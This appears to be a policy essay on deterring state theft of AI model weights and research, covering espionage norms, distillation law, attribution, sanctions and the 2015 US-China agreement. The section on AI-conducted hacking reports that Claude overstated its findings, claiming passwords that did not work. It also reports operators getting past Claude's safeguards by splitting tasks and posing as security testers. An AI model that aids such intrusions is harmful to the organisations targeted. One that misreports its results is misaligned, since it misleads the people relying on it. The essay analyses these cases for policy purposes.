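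Members remain divided over whether new rules should be binding. Russia and several other states want binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, insist on voluntary norms, as Kommersant reported in *Всемирный механизм в действии*. The dispute continued that autumn in the General Assembly's First Committee, where France and Ukraine opposed a Russian draft resolution that favoured a binding treaty, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. The United States told the committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military superintelligence.

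Two specialist groups under the Mechanism were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) lists their subjects as emerging threats to critical infrastructure and the basic capacities that states need to protect it. A state could try to extend this work to AI developers by classing their data centres as critical infrastructure, but the existing norm forbids damaging such infrastructure, and copying model weights leaves it working. EU Cyber Direct expects the Mechanism to concentrate on applying existing norms for now. Its chair also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so the UN could still link the two subjects.

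### Commercial and security espionage

The G20 pledge follows the American view that espionage is acceptable for security but not for commercial gain. President Obama made this a rule for American intelligence agencies in January 2014. They could collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies, and not to give American companies a competitive advantage.

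The usual defence of the distinction between security and commercial espionage is that governments need to know what threatens them, and that an accurate picture of a rival's forces can prevent a war. A government that steals a turbine design for a domestic manufacturer cannot use this defence. The distinction also gives rivals a limit they can both accept, since neither would give up spying altogether.

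Critics point to documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). *The International Legal Regulation of Cyber Espionage*, an article by Buchan, lists the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the reported targets of surveillance. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, responded that the United States collects economic information but does not steal trade secrets for American companies. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel, citing the same documents, reported that the NSA had also broken into the servers of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Der Spiegel reported that the agency had obtained the source code of some Huawei products.

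By the NSA's account, the Huawei operation had a security purpose, which was to learn about the company's ties to the Chinese army and to spy on foreign customers who used its equipment. The disclosures show that an agency can take a company's most valuable secrets and remain within the American rule, though they do not show that the NSA passed Huawei's code to an American competitor. Outsiders have to rely on the agency's own account of what it does with the secrets afterwards.

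The distinction is also less persuasive to states whose companies and armed forces work closely together. China's government owns many of the country's largest companies, and its policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to move technology between civilian industry and the army. Such a government can regard a stronger AI company as a contribution to national defence.

Russia's representative, Alexander Radovitsky, made a related complaint about foreign companies at the July 2026 session. Kommersant reported him saying that the largest technology developers present themselves as neutral but are deeply embedded in their home countries' military-industrial complexes. He drew no conclusion about espionage, but if those companies are part of a military, rival spy agencies can call almost anything they steal from them security intelligence.

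Another objection is that a country with the leading companies and a powerful intelligence service gives up little by renouncing commercial theft, while a country trying to catch up gives up a lot. General international law also gives little support to the American position, since the Tallinn experts saw no legal difference between economic and other cyber espionage.

The distinction still has meaning despite these objections. China and Russia both accepted it in 2015, and stealing a toy maker's designs is commercial espionage whatever the thief claims. Stealing from AI developers is much closer to the line between commercial and other espionage.

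### Weights from a developer with military customers

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a model that one of these companies sells to both the armed forces and millions of ordinary customers. The service says it wants to find weaknesses in a system it may face in war.

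If that is true, the G20 pledge does not apply. The developer could answer that most of its customers are civilians and that the same file would save a domestic competitor the cost of training a model. But the pledge depends on the thief's intent, and who the customers are is only indirect evidence of intent. The legal position could also change after the theft, if the service stole the weights for the army and gave them to a company two years later. The leaders did not specify whether intent counts only at the time of the theft or also when someone first uses the file commercially.

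In the African Union's view, the intelligence service broke the law by entering the network, whatever its purpose, while in the American view it probably did not, provided it caused no damage. TRIPS may not settle the matter either. It may not cover foreign spies, and it has an exception for essential security interests that extends to some trade in goods that supply a military, though a state would have to stretch that wording to cover a secret theft.

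### Secrets that a spy passes to a company

Suppose the service steals an unpublished training method from a developer's internal messages and gives it to a domestic AI company, which uses it to build a better commercial model. This breaks the G20 pledge more clearly than any other AI case. If the service instead persuades an employee to describe the method in person, the pledge does not apply, even though the purpose and the damage are the same.

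TRIPS is more useful here because it applies to the company that receives the secret. The developer can argue that the company acquired the method through someone else's breach of confidence. The developer would have to show that the company knew about the breach or was grossly negligent in failing to know, and an intelligence service is unlikely to tell the company where the method came from. The company may also say that its own researchers had the same idea. Trade secret law generally allows independent invention, and a good researcher might independently discover a method that can be described in a few sentences.

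The state can deny that its purpose was commercial. If the company also supplies the army, the government can say that it passed on the method to improve a military system and that the commercial product came later. Whether that defence succeeds depends on how much weight a mixed motive should carry, which the G20 statement leaves open.

### Answers from paid accounts

Unauthorised distillation is the hardest of these cases for the victim, because the technique itself is legal and a claim has to rest on how the distiller obtained the answers.

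Breach of contract is the simplest claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms have let customers own the answers they receive but forbidden them to use the service to build competing models. A developer can sue a customer who breaks these terms, if it can identify the customer and find a court whose judgment the customer will obey. A contract binds only those who made it, so a laboratory that bought answers from a reseller can argue that it never agreed to the terms.

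Copyright does little to help the developer. American law requires a human author, which a model's answer usually lacks, and the terms of service give the customer whatever rights exist. American hacking law may not help either. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that people entitled to access a computer do not break the main federal hacking statute merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. The developer would have to argue that someone who opened an account under a false identity was never entitled to access.

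The remaining option is trade secret law. The footnote to Article 39 of TRIPS counts breach of contract as a dishonest commercial practice, but the article protects only information that passes its secrecy test, and a developer sells its model's answers to anyone who pays. American and European law also generally allow reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully acquired product to learn how it works.

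The developer's best reply is that enough answers together reveal something secret. Article 39 protects information that is not generally known "as a body", even if its parts are. An American appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), where competitors had used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that taking so many could amount to stealing the underlying database. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Compulife's competitors copied part of an existing database, while a distiller uses the answers to train a new model with different weights. The two sides disagree about whether that new model contains the developer's secret or only imitates the original model's behaviour.

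Chinese law may be less favourable to distillers than the Chinese government's statements suggest. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, forbids businesses to use fraud or get around technical controls to obtain data that a competitor lawfully holds. A developer would still have to persuade a Chinese court that answers generated on request count as such data, and that the rule applies to a service the developer does not offer in China.

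Even if distillation breaks a national law, a state has not necessarily broken international law. International law generally holds a state responsible for a private company's conduct only if the state directs or controls that conduct, or later adopts it as its own. The US agencies alleged only that the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns. A government that knew and did nothing would have broken the G20 pledge only if distillation is theft and inaction counts as support.

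## Catching and punishing state spies

A rule against stealing AI research restrains a government only if that government suffers consequences for breaking it. Before a victim can punish a theft, someone has to notice it, work out who did it, produce evidence that others will accept, and get ministries and allies to agree on a response. Even then, the penalty has to hurt for longer than the stolen research stays useful.

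### Noticing the theft

Google took about a year and a half to discover what Linwei Ding was doing. According to his 2024 indictment, he pasted the contents of internal files into the note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him avoid Google's monitoring. The company became suspicious only in December 2023, and later that month it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

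Insiders are hard to catch because they often have permission to open the files they steal. Hackers have to break in first, but skilled ones can stay for years. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, broke into American telephone companies. Agencies from 13 countries later dated its activity to 2021 or earlier, but the American intrusions became public only in autumn 2024. Intruders who stayed that long at an AI company could copy a large model even under a tight daily limit on outgoing data.

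Once someone has copied a model, nobody can reliably get it back. A court can order a company to return documents and stop using a secret if the company has assets or customers within the court's reach, but it cannot make a foreign intelligence service delete a file or check that every copy is gone. A stolen model does lose value as better ones appear.

### Working out who did it

In February 2024 someone published internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The documents included contracts, meeting records and descriptions of attack techniques. i-Soon's customers included the Ministry of State Security, the police ministry and the army, and it had broken into government systems and telephone companies in Asia and Europe. The BBC and the Japanese broadcaster NHK investigated separately and concluded that the documents were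 genuine. China's Foreign Ministry denied involvement.

In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight employees of the Chinese company i-Soon and two Chinese police officers. The prosecutors alleged that i-Soon hacked some targets on request and others on its own initiative, and that it sold or tried to sell the data to at least 43 bureaus of China's Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security. It allegedly charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

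Attribution is harder when a contractor steals a training method first and looks for a buyer later. Investigators who trace the intrusion to the contractor still have to find the sale to implicate a government, and the government can truthfully deny having ordered the theft. The G20 pledge not to "conduct or support" commercial theft would cover such a purchase only if buying stolen secrets counts as support.

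When an insider takes files, investigators usually know who took them but not for whom. Judge Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions for this reason, and the Justice Department is appealing, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

Criminals also want AI models, so the choice of target is weak evidence of who the attacker is. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* quotes a September 2026 report by Google's threat researchers, who found hackers targeting models and source code to spy, to extort, and to use other people's computing power.

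### Evidence that others will accept

According to Gekker and colleagues, the United States usually identifies who carried out a major cyber operation, often down to the specific group. They consider it harder to produce proof that the public will find credible, which lets the accused government keep denying responsibility.

The best evidence often comes from secret sources. Suppose an American agency learns of a theft because it can read the thief's internal messages. If it publishes them, the thief will change systems and the agency won't be able to see the next operation. If it publishes only its conclusion, other governments have to take its word. A criminal trial increases the risk of exposing the source, because the defence can demand to see the evidence.

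The i-Soon leak avoided this problem because the documents came from neither the accused government nor a rival intelligence service that had to protect its methods, but governments cannot count on such leaks.

### How large a penalty would have to be

A simple condition shows how these difficulties add up. Theft is deterred only if

detection × attribution × response × penalty > value gained.

The first three terms are probabilities. Detection is the chance that the victim notices the theft, attribution is the chance that investigators then identify the thief, and response is the chance that governments then agree to act. The penalty is what the thief loses if governments act.

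If, for illustration, the probabilities of detection, attribution and response are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, their product is 0.15, so the thief expects to face a penalty about one time in seven. To deter the theft of a model worth $1 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion ÷ 0.15, or about $6.7 billion.

| Case | Detection | Attribution | Response | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed to deter a $1 billion theft |
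|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | $6.7 billion |
| Much better detection | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 | $3.7 billion |
| Response certain | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.30 | $3.3 billion |
| Response unlikely | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 | $33.3 billion |

Nobody knows the true values, and they would differ between hacking a server and recruiting an engineer. Governments are also less willing to impose severe penalties, which hurt their own countries and invite retaliation, but the condition treats the chance of a response and the size of the penalty as independent. If a government tripled the threatened penalty from $6.7 billion to $20 billion, but its chance of acting fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the thief's expected loss would drop from $1 billion to $600 million.

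Deterrence depends more on the thief's beliefs about getting caught than on the real odds. An intelligence service that thinks it will never get caught will not be deterred by detection it doesn't know about. The value of a stolen model may also be military, and a government that fears losing a war might steal one whatever the punishment. The people punished may not be the ones who benefit, as when prosecutors charge a contractor's employees while the ministry keeps the data. A state already under heavy sanctions also has less to lose from its next theft.

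The condition also assumes that every attempt succeeds. Better security can lower the penalty needed to deter spying. If it cut the chance of success to one in five, the expected gain would fall from $1 billion to $200 million, and a penalty of about $1.3 billion would be enough, as long as governments also punished failed attempts.

### Indictments and expulsions

An indictment lets a government publish detailed accusations without a trial, and it makes foreign travel risky for the people it names. Most of the accused stay in China, which does not extradite its citizens. The i-Soon defendants were all at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

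Some accused spies are arrested when they travel abroad. In 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer who had tried to obtain aircraft engine secrets from GE Aviation. He became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He returned to China two years later in a prisoner exchange. In July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, whom American prosecutors accuse of stealing Covid-19 research and hacking email servers for Chinese intelligence. His lawyer said the police had arrested the wrong person.

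The people arrested lose years of their lives, and the arrests may make it harder to recruit hackers who want to travel. It is much less clear that indictments change what governments order. The most promising example is the 2014 indictment of five Chinese military officers, which was followed in 2015 by an agreement between the United States and China.

Expulsions work against spies who operate from embassies. European governments expelled about 600 Russian officials in 2022, and the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, judged that over 400 of them were spies. He called the expulsions a major strategic blow to Russian intelligence. Two years later he reported that Russia was relying more on criminals and private operatives, so the expulsions had disrupted its methods without ending its operations.

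In July 2020 the United States ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, which it accused of being a centre for stealing intellectual property. China closed the American consulate in Chengdu in return. Closing a consulate can remove officers who recruit researchers, but it doesn't stop hackers who work from China.

### Sanctions and entity listings

US financial sanctions typically freeze a target's American assets and bar Americans from doing business with it. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a cybersecurity company it tied directly to Salt Typhoon, and Yin Kecheng, a hacker it linked to a break-in at the Treasury itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *Treasury Sanctions Company, Hacker Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) lists three earlier actions against Chinese hacking contractors since March 2024.

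The sanctions did not stop the group. Canadian authorities reported that hackers who were probably part of Salt Typhoon compromised a Canadian telephone company's equipment in mid-February 2025, about a month after the sanctions. A firm that sells to Chinese ministries may have few American assets to freeze, and its customers do not need American banks to pay it.

Sanctions can also come very late. In March 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Zhou Shuai, who allegedly sold data that he and Yin had stolen, and the State Department offered up to $2 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of either man. Yin had allegedly been hacking for over a decade by then. The Justice Department announced charges against both men the same day, some for hacking that Yin allegedly did between 2013 and 2015, according to dpa-AFX's *US Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Hackers Who Sold Data From Sensitive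 Networks* (2025).

Being put on the Commerce Department's Entity List can do more damage to a company that depends on American suppliers, because listed companies need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. In October 2018 the department listed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker accused of stealing memory chip designs from the American company Micron. American suppliers withdrew their engineers, and within months Jinhua's plans for mass production had stalled. In 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua of the theft charges.

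The Jinhua case is strong evidence that a listing can hurt a company, even one that prosecutors later fail to convict. Listings are attractive against espionage because they are faster and require less proof than prosecution, but this also makes it easier for China to dismiss them as economic warfare.

A listing is less of a threat to a developer that already operates without the best American chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department listed Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.AI, for aiding military modernisation. If the September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is correct, Z.AI still distilled American models afterwards. The listing restricts exports to the company, but Z.AI could still reach those models through resellers and false accounts.

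### Joint attribution and the trade truce

On 19 July 2021 the United States and its allies jointly condemned China's hacking. The statements centred on the hacking earlier that year of Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server program. Britain said the attack had affected more than a quarter of a million servers worldwide and had probably allowed the hackers to acquire intellectual property. The United States attributed the attack with high confidence to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, the European Union and NATO also issued statements.

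Their statements differed. The EU said the activity came from Chinese territory but did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. NATO acknowledged the accusations its members had made but did not make its own. These differences allowed governments with large trading interests in China to take part, but they weakened the message.

The allies imposed no joint sanctions. Three months earlier, the United States had sanctioned Russia and expelled ten of its diplomats over an espionage campaign conducted through SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. China faced only public blame and an American indictment of four people over separate, older hacking. Chinese operations continued, and Salt Typhoon was already active that year. Joint attribution may still have been useful preparation, since allies who have agreed on who was responsible can more easily impose a penalty together.

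In December 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the Salt Typhoon intrusions. Washington reportedly did not want to endanger the trade truce that President Trump and Xi Jinping had reached that October. It had already detected the intrusions, named the group and sanctioned one of its contractors, but by this account it was unwilling to penalize the ministry itself.

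Britain instead sanctioned i-Soon and another Chinese contractor that same month. Both are private companies, and sanctioning them carries less diplomatic risk than sanctioning a ministry.

### Threatened and actual penalties in 2026

By June 2026, a panel of American agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. But the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The case against DeepSeek was that it had helped China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026).

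On 22 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies over distillation itself, writing on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" if their covert campaigns amounted to theft. Güldoğan (2026), in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*, reported the post that day. CNN quoted the same words in September without giving their date, alongside news of the three agencies' advisory, which made the threat look like a response to the advisory.

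Bessent did not define when distillation becomes theft, which is the most important question. AP reported that he also told an audience in Dallas on 8 September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If that is right, distillation is worth less to China than the advisory suggests, and a smaller penalty might deter it. But a company can profit greatly from a cheap model almost as good as the leader's.

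American industry was also divided. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly disagreed with the alarm about Chinese AI, according to *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia has an interest in keeping access to Chinese customers.

China's September threat of countermeasures over distillation was credible because China had already retaliated in other disputes. On 5 August it tightened controls on exports of drone parts and technology to the United States, put six American entities on a countermeasure list over sanctions related to Xinjiang, and opened a security investigation into imported printing and copying equipment, according to *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

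The next American sanctions concerned the Ding case. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. It accused MiraclePlus of buying a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

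The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The espionage charges had failed on whether the thief meant to help a foreign government. The act does not require proof of that intent, so it suits cases where the theft is clear but the state's role is not. It also lets the government punish investors without first proving in court what they knew.

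China's Commerce Ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Global Times' *China urges US to lift sanctions on five Chinese firms* reported that the ministry threatened countermeasures unless Washington lifted the sanctions, but Associated Press noted that the ministry did not specify any.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The main target was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. One of the others, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reported that the department had last added companies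 to the list in October 2025.

By the end of November, four months after Bessent's threat, the Commerce Department had not listed any company for distillation, and the Treasury had not publicly sanctioned one for it. The delay may reflect a search for better evidence, legal caution, or diplomacy, as Trump hosted Xi in September. Chinese developers could reasonably conclude that the threat depended on trade relations.

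### The case for a declared policy

In a July 2026 paper, Gekker and colleagues argue that the United States should decide in advance how it would respond to attacks on its AI industry. They propose a detailed, largely classified strategy for officials and a shorter public statement for potential attackers. The statement would commit the government to punishing the theft of model weights or sabotage of AI infrastructure with measures such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties. The proposal does not rely on threats of mutual sabotage, which some strategists favour.

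The main argument for stating penalties in advance is that they cannot deter an attacker who doesn't expect them. The US government has never said clearly what it would do if a foreign state stole from a private AI developer. If it decides how to respond only after a theft, it risks a confrontation without having had the chance to deter the theft. Setting a policy beforehand would also let officials check their legal powers and weigh proportionate responses without the pressure of a crisis.

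A small group ranked this idea highly. The researchers interviewed five of the 30 experts they invited, then held a workshop where 14 participants rated the importance of possible projects from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take. The researchers converted the importance ratings to -10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4.

On that scale, a deterrence strategy came first with an average of 46.89, barely ahead of sharing intelligence with AI laboratories at 46.75. (A heading in the paper labels deterrence tenth, which contradicts the scores.) The averages imply that nine people rated deterrence, and four of them gave it the top mark. Twelve rated intelligence sharing, with five giving it the top mark and six the next highest. On the original scale, the order reverses, with deterrence averaging 4.0 and intelligence sharing about 4.3.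 Opinion was also more divided on deterrence than on most other projects. The result shows that some experts consider deterrence extremely important, but it is weak evidence that deterrence matters most.

Gekker and colleagues also warn that the policy could backfire. If the government publicly promises a specific penalty, it may have to either escalate a dispute it would rather settle or break its word. They therefore recommend keeping some ambiguity about the exact response. A penalty that is too harsh could start a cycle of retaliation and lose international support. If the government publicly names AI laboratories as strategic assets, rivals could also conclude that the laboratories are valuable and poorly protected, which could encourage the attacks the policy is meant to prevent.

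Ambiguous threats have drawbacks too. Bessent's statement that sanctions were "on the table" was already an ambiguous threat, and the government did not carry it out in the following months. After the Salt Typhoon and DeepSeek decisions, a new declaration would be credible only if Washington showed that it would act even when a trade deal was at stake. It could start with smaller penalties that it is sure to impose. In the condition above, doubling the likelihood of a response deters as much as doubling the penalty, and is probably less dangerous.

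### When an AI system does the hacking

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for an espionage campaign. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few.

The operators set up a system in which Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. They got around its safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, or presented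 public information as secret.

Automation gives defenders less time. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, faster than any team of people could work or any security analyst could read alerts. But the speed and volume also make an attack conspicuous. Because the attackers used a commercial model, Anthropic could see their instructions, which victims rarely can, as well as the intrusions. It could also close the attackers' accounts and warn the targets.

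Investigators often attribute attacks by recognising a group's custom tools, working hours and habits, but the campaign relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. On the other hand, the operators' instructions to a model may reveal more about their aims than traces on a victim's server. Anthropic published little of the technical evidence, however, and outside security researchers complained that they could not check its claim that the Chinese state was behind the campaign.

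The size of an operation will also become a less reliable clue to who is behind it. An operation against 30 organisations at once used to suggest a large team, and therefore a government. If a few people can direct the same effort, a contractor or criminal group could look like a state, which gives state services another way to deny responsibility. A smaller team also has fewer employees who might leak its contracts, as happened at i-Soon.

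Developers lose the advantage Anthropic had if attackers run a model on their own computers. Attackers can already do this with models whose developers publish the weights. Anyone who stole the weights of a more capable model could use it for further espionage, including against its developer, without sending the developer any requests.

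## Agreements between rivals

In September 2015 the United States and China promised each other not to hack companies for trade secrets to benefit their own industries. Their agreement is the closest available test of a rule against stealing AI research, since the same two governments would have to agree to that rule. A private security company also counted Chinese break-ins before and after the promise.

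### The indictment and the sanctions threat

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army, on 31 counts. The United States had never before charged foreign officials with this kind of hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* names five companies in the nuclear, metals and solar industries and one labour union as the victims.

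The alleged thefts closely matched what Chinese companies needed at the time. In 2010, while the American company Westinghouse was building four nuclear plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company, an officer allegedly stole Westinghouse's designs for the plants' pipes. In 2012 another officer allegedly took files on costs and production from SolarWorld, a solar manufacturer, at about the time American officials found that Chinese competitors were selling below fair value.

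Prosecutors also alleged that the unit assigned a programmer to work for a state-owned company, for which he built a secret database on the iron and steel industries. No public evidence links the Chinese state this closely to the companies accused of distilling American AI models. But none of the five officers has stood trial, so no court has tested the allegations against them.

In April 2015 President Obama signed an order authorising sanctions on hackers and on companies that profit from stolen secrets. By that summer, news reports suggested that his administration was ready to use the order against state-owned companies and senior officials, according to *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations policy brief by Segal and Laskai. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", as the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's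 September 2015 State Visit* records.

Xi Jinping was due in Washington a week later, and sanctions would have overshadowed his visit. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate.

### What the two governments promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) on the visit, each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The word "knowingly" helps a government that buys stolen secrets from a contractor without asking where they came from. The G20 adopted nearly the same words two months later but left out "knowingly".

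Like the G20 pledge, the agreement covered only theft by computer for commercial ends. A few months earlier, the US government had discovered that hackers whom officials linked to China had taken the records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said the United States would have done the same given the chance. The agreement did nothing to prevent another such theft. Segal and Laskai point out that it might not have protected defence contractors or makers of dual-use technology either, because hackers who targeted them could have had a security motive.

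The United States and China also set up a hotline and twice-yearly talks between ministers. According to the White House fact sheet, the talks would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious hacking. Nobody had the job of deciding whether a government had broken its promise not to steal. One of the Chinese participants was the Ministry of State Security, which American prosecutors later accused of directing commercial theft.

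*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), the official White House transcript, shows how Obama and Xi addressed private hacking. Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this but said he expected governments to take such hacking seriously once they learned of it and to cooperate in enforcing the law. To cover companies that copy models without government orders, an agreement on AI would need to put a similar duty in writing.

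"The question now is, are words followed by actions?" Obama said. He announced no sanctions that day but kept the power to impose them, including for past hacking.

Other governments then sought the same promise. Britain obtained one in October 2015, and Australia and Canada followed in 2017.

### FireEye's count

The best public data come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American network security company FireEye. The company examined 72 groups that it believed operated from China or served Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it found 262 compromises, defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected organisations in the United States and 80 affected those elsewhere.

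FireEye drew on its investigations of break-ins, a monitoring service it ran for clients, and data from its security products, so it saw mainly its own customers' networks. It assigned intrusions to groups using clues such as language settings left in malicious software. It was also unsure how much the Chinese government directed each of the 72 groups, since they probably included contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals as well as soldiers.

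FireEye charted the number of active compromises each month. Segal and Laskai give the figure for February 2013, and Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives the figures for three later months.

| Month | Active compromises | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | The month a public report exposed Unit 61398 |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | One month before the indictment |
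| July 2015 | 40 | Two months before the agreement |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Eight months after the agreement |

Almost half of the decline between April 2014 and May 2016 came before July 2015, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It also noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, and Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

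The monthly figures probably count long intrusions in more than one month. April 2014 accounts for more than a quarter of the 262 compromises, which would be odd if each compromise were counted only in the month it began. So the decline could partly reflect victims expelling old intruders, as well as fewer new break-ins.

When the study was released, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 percent fall over two years and said China appeared to be keeping its pledge. FireEye more cautiously called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" and gave equal attention to Xi's reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure.

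Hacking of companies had not stopped either. The security company FireEye linked 13 Chinese groups to breaches of corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. CrowdStrike, a competitor, reported that the day after the two presidents spoke, it blocked an intrusion by hackers tied to the Chinese government.

### Rival explanations for the decline

One explanation for the decline is that Xi was reorganising the army. He centralised its hacking units and cracked down on officers who used state resources for private gain, which would have reduced freelance theft regardless of what he had promised Obama. The largest change, a new Strategic Support Force that took in the army's cyber units, came only at the end of 2015, so it cannot explain why the decline began in mid-2014, although the anti-corruption campaign might.

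Hackers may also have become better at hiding. After a 2014 report exposed one group's favourite tool, the group wrote replacements, some designed to avoid detection. But not every group hid better. FireEye followed another group that kept the same tools for two years while it broke into chemical companies.

Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have been moving commercial espionage from the army to the more skilled Ministry of State Security. The number of attacks would fall during the move, then recover with attacks that were harder to detect. On this view, China used the agreement to win diplomatic credit for changes it had already planned and "just intended to stop getting caught".

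Some hackers changed targets. One group that had broken into several American organisations stopped attacking them and compromised organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan instead. It continued to use American servers as a base.

Later American accusations fit the move to civilian intelligence fairly well. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. The alleged hacking ran from 2011 to May 2017, through the supposed pause. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men who allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The deputy attorney general said their hacking violated China's commitments.

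A month before those charges, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, had also accused China of breaking the agreement. But Reuters reported that he also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. His statement supports the view that the decline was real, because the NSA can see much more than a private company can. Joyce was also criticising China at the time and had little reason to give it credit.

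American pressure probably helped cause a real but temporary fall in the most visible hacking. The timing suggests that the indictment and the threat of sanctions mattered at least as much as the promise that followed. The evidence does not show that China gave up commercial espionage, or how much theft went undetected. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, so if Beijing had been holding back to protect the relationship, it had less reason to keep doing so.

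### Why AI is a harder case

A 90 percent fall in attacks would protect an AI model less than it would protect ordinary trade secrets. Stealing pipe designs from one company and cost data from another does separate damage each time, so 90 percent fewer thefts means roughly 90 percent less harm. With a frontier model, a single successful theft may do as much damage as many.

An agreement to limit spying can help much more if good security has already made each attempt unlikely to work. Suppose an agreement cuts the number of attempts to copy a model's weights from 100 a year to 10, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If each has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year falls from almost 100 percent to about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If each has a 1 percent chance, it falls from about 63 percent to about 10 percent.

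A rival's compliance would also be harder to check. FireEye could see a trend because it had hundreds of intrusions to count. Only a few companies hold frontier models, and a year without a known theft could mean that the rival held back, that defences worked, or that a theft went undetected. No government would let foreign inspectors search its intelligence agencies for copied files.

Commercial use of a stolen model is easier to observe than the theft itself. If a company sold a service based on the model, the original developer could compare the two models' answers for shared quirks, although further training could disguise the copy. Outsiders would therefore be more likely to detect commercial use, which the 2015 promise was meant to prevent, than military use on a closed network.

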